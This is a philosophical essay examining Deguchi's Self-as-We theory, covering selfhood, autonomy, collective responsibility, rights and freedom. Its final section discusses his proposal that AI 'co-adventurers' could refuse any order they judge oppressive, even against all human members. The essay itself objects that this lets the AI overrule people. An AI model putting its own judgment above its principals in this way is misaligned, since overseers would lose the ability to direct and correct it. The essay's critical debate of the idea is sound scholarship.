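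The third layer connects such experiences over time. Deguchi points to depersonalisation-derealisation disorder, in which people still feel an "I" and a world but find that both have lost coherence. He thinks the second layer still works in these patients but the third has failed. The fourth layer is the hero of the story people tell about their own lives. This hero is a fiction shaped by societies, for instance through initiation rites that a person experiences as death and rebirth. Deguchi does not insist on the four layers and accepts that other accounts of the "I" would also fit the We-turn.

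### Can the "I" oppose the whole?

The critics who compare Deguchi with Nishida argue that none of these layers can stand in real tension with the whole, as something like Kant's autonomous individual could. Nishida held that the individual and the world both depend on and contradict each other, and he traced moral obligation to this contradiction. Tetsurō Watsuji, also associated with the Kyoto School, likewise based his ethics on a tension between the individual and the community. The critics accept that Deguchi does not reduce the "I" to the We. But they think he must either exclude an "I" that opposes the whole or treat it as a fiction, and that he treats it as a fiction.

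The criticism underrates the "I" as final decider. A conscript who refuses to fire can stop the shooting he was supposed to take part in, so his power to decide is real. Deguchi also holds that a We can be bad and that its members have a duty to improve it, which would make little sense if they could not oppose it.

But the conscript's refusal is an action too. It needs air, a language and perhaps the example of earlier refusers, so for Deguchi a We does the refusing. The conflict is then between one We and another, and the conscript belongs to both. Deguchi can explain how someone resists a particular We, but not how an individual could stand against the We as such. For Watsuji and Nishida, ethics depends on such opposition. Deguchi might not regret this, since he denies that anyone can step outside every We.

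### The falconer's history

The critic who treats the Self-as-We as a social ontology objects that Deguchi describes the "I" as if time had stopped. A falconer learns from the hawk as well as from a teacher, and falconer and hawk hunt well together only after long practice. The skill behind the falconer's split-second decision comes from years with this hawk and perhaps with many earlier ones. Deguchi would say that only the falconer has to be present at the final stage. The critic replies that the hawks are also indirectly present, because the falconer is partly made up of what happened with them, much as a tree is made up of rings that record past weather.

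Deguchi's rule for membership already includes the earlier hawks in the We if they were necessary for the decision. The objection is stronger against his claim about the final stage, which assumes that we can separate the "I" from the others who formed it. The third and fourth layers do little to answer this objection, because they concern how people experience and narrate their lives, whereas the falconer's training changed what the falconer can do.

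In the later slides, Deguchi shows how the "I" continues through time. He draws the We of a short action as a circle and its members as points inside it. He treats a human life as one very long action, so the circles join up into a "WE tube" and each member traces a line along it. The bicycle's line leaves the tube when I get off and start work, while the "I line" stays inside for as long as I live. This also eases the worry about having a new self with each action, because the We that lives my life lasts as long as I do. In the 2023 lecture, however, Deguchi left it optional whether to count a whole life as a single action.

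Deguchi calls the "I" the only permanent member of this tube. That cannot be quite right, since gravity is always part of it too. The picture also does not show how members change one another. The hawk's line runs beside the falconer's for some years and then ends, but the falconer's line looks unchanged.

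## The contrast with autonomy, and what follows for responsibility, freedom and machines

Deguchi contrasts the We with a view of human beings that he attributes, "roughly and generally speaking", to modern Western philosophy. In this view, individuals think, communicate and control nature by their own powers, and above all they can act and decide alone. Advocates of this view base human dignity, freedom and irreplaceability on this self-sufficiency. Deguchi thinks the first incapability thesis removes that foundation, because it implies that nobody is self-sufficient in this way.

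### The naked I

Deguchi calls the self-sufficient individual the "naked I", the person who would remain after taking off every We like a costume. He takes the phrase from Kierkegaard, whose ideal self, as Deguchi reads him, strips off other people and society and stands alone before God. Deguchi considers this self an illusion, because taking off every We would leave nothing.

Some people do suffer from this illusion, such as the self-made businessman who forgets his staff and the public roads. Philosophers who held it are harder to find. Kierkegaard's self is not self-sufficient, since it stands before God, and in *The Sickness Unto Death* it escapes despair only by resting in the power that established it. Kierkegaard wanted people to stop letting the crowd decide how they should live, which they can do while still depending on others for food.

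### Zero-sum autonomy

In *From Incapability to We-Turn*, Deguchi defines individual autonomy as a zero-sum game in which I have less autonomy when other people exercise more. It is under threat from anything that might determine my actions in my place, such as an almighty God, the laws of physics, other people or social conditions. He argues that this autonomy disappears once every action is collective. The members of a We collaborate, and he describes collaboration as a relationship in which nobody plays the zero-sum game.

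But the zero-sum game can continue inside a We, because Deguchi says that members collaborate only "in the broad sense", whether they intend to or not. In that sense a robber collaborates with the victim who hands over a wallet, since the robbery needs both of them, yet the robber still gains control at the victim's expense. In his later slides, Deguchi similarly treats people subject to power as indispensable members of the We that exercises it, although the relationship is one-sided.

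The zero-sum definition also doesn't fit many ordinary cases of autonomy. A teacher who shows a child how to read uses her own judgement and makes the child more independent. Deguchi would presumably welcome the example, but it is a reason to reject the definition, which people can do without giving up autonomy.

### Governing oneself and needing others

Kant's autonomy is self-government, which means acting on reasons of one's own. It differs from self-sufficiency, which means needing nothing from anyone else. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a person is autonomous because her will gives itself the moral law rather than taking it from her desires or an authority. Kant even argued from human need to the duty to help others. He reasoned that a man who never wants to help cannot will that everyone behave as he does, because he too will sometimes need other people's love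 and sympathy.

Deguchi comes closer to Kant when he describes autonomy as not being determined by anything else, since Kant required the will to be independent of outside causes. But needing something is different from being determined by it. I need oxygen to make a decision, but oxygen does not determine what I decide.

Feminist philosophers criticised the self-sufficient individual long before Deguchi did, and many of them kept the idea of autonomy. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in "Reconceiving Autonomy" (1989) that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers and friends. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected views of this kind in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Care ethics, which starts from the fact that everyone begins life dependent on care, has revised the idea in a similar way. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held understands autonomy partly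 as the ability to reshape one's relationships. On these views, help from others often increases a person's autonomy, rather than reducing it as in the zero-sum game.

The French philosopher Paul Ricœur is a less obvious target for Deguchi's argument than his *Oneself as Another* (1990) suggests. In that book he described a capable human being who can speak, act, tell the story of a life and take responsibility. But in the later essay "Autonomy and Vulnerability" he argued that the same person is both autonomous and fragile, so that autonomy is a task at which people may fail. Incapability is therefore always in the background of capability. Deguchi means an incapability that everyone shares and no help can remove, whereas Ricœur had in mind inabilities that vary from person to person, such as not being able to put one's case into words, and that others can often help to overcome.

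Deguchi has since moved towards these revisers. In the later slides, he redefines autonomy as a permanent final say in collective decisions. He adds that when a person and an AI decide something together, the decision does not respect the person's final say if the AI has brainwashed her, controls her or has made her addicted to it. He therefore has to explain which kinds of influence leave a decision hers. Theorists of relational autonomy have worked on this question for decades. The incapability thesis cannot answer it, because a brainwashed person and a well-advised one both depend on others.

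### Responsibility for what "We" do

Deguchi accepts the usual idea that whoever performs an action is responsible for it. Since he has argued that the We performs it, he holds the We responsible. He also makes responsibility depend on what came of the action and how each member affected the result, rather than on whether someone began it autonomously. All members share the responsibility, but their shares vary with the kind of agency they have and how much of it they exert.

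Deguchi's main example is a bicycle accident in which a pedestrian is hurt. The rider bears the heaviest responsibility, as an intentional and moral agent. If a defective part contributed, someone replaces it or throws it away, and if the wheel hit a stone, someone removes the stone. He regards these measures as ways of holding the part and the stone accountable. But a careful owner also replaces a worn brake before it fails, when there is nothing to hold it accountable for.

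The shares of responsibility are also hard to explain by results alone. A faulty brake may affect the outcome more than a rider who did everything right. If the rider's share is still heavier because he is a moral agent, it depends on what he could understand and choose, roughly as the older view held. Or suppose one rider speeds for fun, another speeds because a gunman forces her to, and both hit someone. Deguchi could give the gunman most of the responsibility in the second case because he too affected the result, but the obvious reason to lighten the rider's share is that the gunman took away her choice.

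In another example, a stranger commits a crime in a neighbouring town. The offender bears the most responsibility, but I have a duty as a citizen to make such crimes less likely, for instance by helping to reduce poverty. In the January 2023 lecture, where the crime is a murder, Deguchi compares this duty to preparing for natural disasters.

The duty is plausible, but it does not follow from his account of the doer. By his rule, I belong to the We that commits the crime only if the crime could not have happened without me, and it would probably have happened even if I had lived abroad. I have the duty because I live in a society that I can help to change. The political theorist Iris Marion Young reached a similar conclusion in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) without relying on a collective doer. She separated blame for a past harm from the responsibility people share for changing the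 social structures they take part in. On her distinction, Deguchi's rider is to blame for a past harm, while his citizen shares responsibility for changing society.

### From who acts to who should answer

The critics who compare Deguchi with Nishida object more generally that someone could agree that the We does everything and still assign responsibility and rights to the autonomous "I", even if that "I" is partly a fiction. A new theory of what causes actions need not change the rules by which people hold one another responsible.

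Deguchi's best reply is the premise that the responsible party is the one who acts. Anyone who accepts this, and also accepts that the doer is collective, has to accept collective responsibility. But the premise has exceptions, since an employer may have to pay for damage that an employee negligently caused. It is also persuasive mainly because people imagine a doer who understands what it is doing and could be given a reason to stop. Neither is true of the We, so a reader can accept that the We is the doer without accepting that it is answerable for anything.

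Deguchi could fairly ask in return why courts should be organised around a fiction. One answer is that blaming individuals only for their own choices protects them from punishment for what others did. This is a moral argument, and Deguchi can offer moral arguments too, such as that shared responsibility directs attention to poverty as well as to the offender. His proposals about responsibility may succeed on those grounds, but the derivation from the bicycle example would then contribute little to them.

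### Rights for the other members

Deguchi ties rights to responsibility, so the We has rights first, and its members share them. Animals, artifacts and the natural environment therefore have some rights, though lighter ones than human beings do. He cites the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights as a precedent for group rights.

In the later slides, he arranges the members like the rings of a tree. Those with the fullest rights are in the innermost ring, and their claims normally take priority over claims from further out. Only human beings are there at present, because they are active moral agents, not because they are human. Things in the outermost ring have at least an "anti-disposal right", which means nobody may throw them away without a special reason, such as damage beyond repair. Owners become "keepers", with a duty to reuse or recycle what they no longer want.

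Moral agency is an awkward basis for this ranking. In the January 2023 lecture, Deguchi lists small children among persons who lack morality, yet he surely does not want to move them to an outer ring. He protects adults who behave immorally because he thinks they may be "morally weak" and unable to do better. The same reasoning would protect children, but their place would then depend on their vulnerability rather than on moral agency. The capacity to suffer would also explain why a dog matters more than a stone. Deguchi may partly accept this, because he mentions the absence of consciousness and pain when he puts today's AI in the outermost ring.

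One contributor to the special issue, who draws on Daoism, objects that Deguchi largely ignores animals. If cows, pigs and chickens had a right against disposal, the critic argues, people could no longer eat them. Deguchi could reply that the rings normally put human interests first. But if a preference for pork justifies killing a pig, the right gives the pig very little protection.

### Freedom as softening

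Deguchi argues that autonomy is only one of several ideas of freedom. Each, he says, involves release from a bad constraint and concerns action. For autonomy, the bad constraint is having something else determine how an action begins. For a Mahayana Buddhist idea, called *jizai* in Japanese, it is any limit on the power to carry an action out. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, freedom is a kind of sauntering, in which no rules govern how a person acts.

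Deguchi's own idea of freedom concerns the purpose or result of an action. It depends on what he calls "neo-Romanticism", the thesis that goodness, happiness and freedom are identical by definition, so that defining a good We also defines a free one. He describes the good We by contrast with a bad one, which is totalitarian, like the state in Orwell's *1984*. A bad We is hostile to outsiders and forces its members to serve fixed interests and values. Deguchi calls such a We "hard" because it has a hard shell and rigid members. A good We is soft, and he defines freedom as being softened or making the We softer.

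This definition excludes much of what people value in freedom. A reader who chooses between two novels makes no We more or less totalitarian, so it is unclear how her choice could be free. Most people would say that a voter who helps to elect a dictator misuses his freedom, but Deguchi has to say that the voter did not act freely, however independently he decided.

Another difficulty is that a We can be improved by force. Suppose a government compels its citizens to take refugees into their homes. The country becomes more open to outsiders, yet the citizens would hardly call themselves free. Deguchi can answer that compulsion makes the We harder on the inside. That is a good answer, but it means a soft We has to let its members act on their own decisions, so the freedom that was supposed to replace individual autonomy includes some of it.

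Neo-Romanticism also has a problem, because it treats goodness and well-being as the same thing. Deguchi describes well-being as the smooth performance of actions that soften the We. A dissident who resists a dictatorship from prison is doing good, but little that she does goes smoothly, so she has goodness without well-being.

### The worry about a totalitarian We

The Daoist-inspired critic argues that Deguchi puts the We before the "I" and subordinates the "I" to it, so a totalitarian We is bound to appear. Deguchi's remedy is a moral duty, shared by every member, to make the We less totalitarian. The critic fears that this duty could be totalitarian too, because it would seem to bind even the victims of a bad We. For example, a man who beats his wife could tell her that she too is responsible for improving their household.

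"Bound to appear" is too strong, since Deguchi presents the hard We as a danger and gives a standard for condemning it. In the later slides, Deguchi writes that a good We has an "empty centre", where nobody's interests or values occupy the middle and no member exists only to serve another. A household that revolves around a violent husband fails this test because of him.

Deguchi's later slides partly answer the critic's further complaint that he does not vary the moral duty with a member's position. In them, stones have only the passive duty of being put to good use, while human beings must act well themselves. This does not help the wife, because she and her husband are the same kind of agent. To protect her, Deguchi would have to weight the duty by what each person has done and has the power to change. He could do this, since he already weights responsibility for accidents by each member's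 part in them.

Deguchi also wants to avoid enforcing the duty by coercion. He considers power bad in principle because it is one-sided, and would keep it for emergencies. He prefers what biologists call allogrooming, which includes monkeys grooming one another and, in humans, kind words, shared meals and dancing. If a member is about to violate someone's rights, the others draw the "agitated" member into the circle and calm him down. This is gentler than a police force, but groups also use friendly attention to make people conform, and someone has to judge whether a member is agitated or has a legitimate complaint.

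Deguchi's idea of an exclusionary We raises a further difficulty. By his own rule, what an action requires determines who belongs to the We that performs it, and nobody can be voted out of it. A community can expel people, so when Deguchi criticises exclusion he must be thinking of the We as a community. The two meanings of We can still support each other. A country that deports the migrants who harvest its food treats people its own actions depend on as outsiders. This is probably the best argument from Deguchi's theory of action to an open society, though it gives no reason to admit a refugee whom nobody needs.

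### Machines as fellows

The title of Deguchi's 2023 talk announces a "WE-standard" for the ethics of AI and robots. By this standard, an artifact is good only if it softens the We that it and its users belong to. In the January 2023 lecture he tests the idea on the "foodphone", an example from the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek of an app that estimates calories and nutrients from photographs of meals. The app may lead people, without their noticing, to see dinner with friends as health management. On Deguchi's reading, Verbeek's standard forbids such hidden influence because it violates a person's autonomy. Deguchi would allow an artifact to nudge people as long as the We becomes less exclusionary or oppressive. An app that secretly manipulated its users into tolerance might therefore pass his test, though his later demand that AI respect a person's final say would rule out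 the worst cases.

The lecture also introduces the "e-person", an artifact that behaves as if it had a personality, and leaves open whether anyone can build one. Deguchi rejects Joanna Bryson's proposal, in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), that robots should simply serve goals set by humans. He also rejects Mois Navon's milder version, in which a virtuous master treats the robot with dignity but not as a companion. He wants people and e-persons to be "co-adventurers" who accept equal risks in a joint project on the understanding that they will share its benefits equally. Human interests may still have priority, but the e-person must not exist only to serve them.

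A co-adventurer may refuse more orders than a servant may. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws let a robot disobey a human order only to prevent harm to a human being. Deguchi's e-person could refuse any order that would make the We more exclusionary or oppressive, even if all the human members supported it. In the later slides, where he calls the relationship "fellowship", AI has a duty to prevent such misuse, and people must design it to do so. This could stop a dictator from using AI against a minority. But it would also let the AI or its designers overrule everyone else on what counts as oppression. Deguchi forbids AI to act as a master, but he does not explain who would settle such a dispute.

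Deguchi sets a high standard for full partnership. He calls a machine that could only do good a "moral vending machine". To be a moral agent, a machine would need inclinations to do wrong and would have to struggle against them, sometimes without success. An equal partner would therefore have to be capable of wrongdoing. An AI that has learned racism from its training data does not qualify, because it has not struggled against anything, and Deguchi calls it a vending machine that works badly. The later slides place current AI among the passive members of the We, so for now the duties of fellowship fall mostly on people.

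Deguchi also returns to his fear that AI will leave human beings with no intellectual role. Scientists measure the speed of light by several methods because each has hidden errors that can't be found using that method alone. He reasons that human beings and AI likewise have biases that neither can find alone, so AI will need people however intelligent it becomes. Here, unlike in his appeal to incapability, Deguchi identifies something that people contribute. But different kinds of AI could also check one another, and human judgements would add little if they were much less accurate than the AI's.
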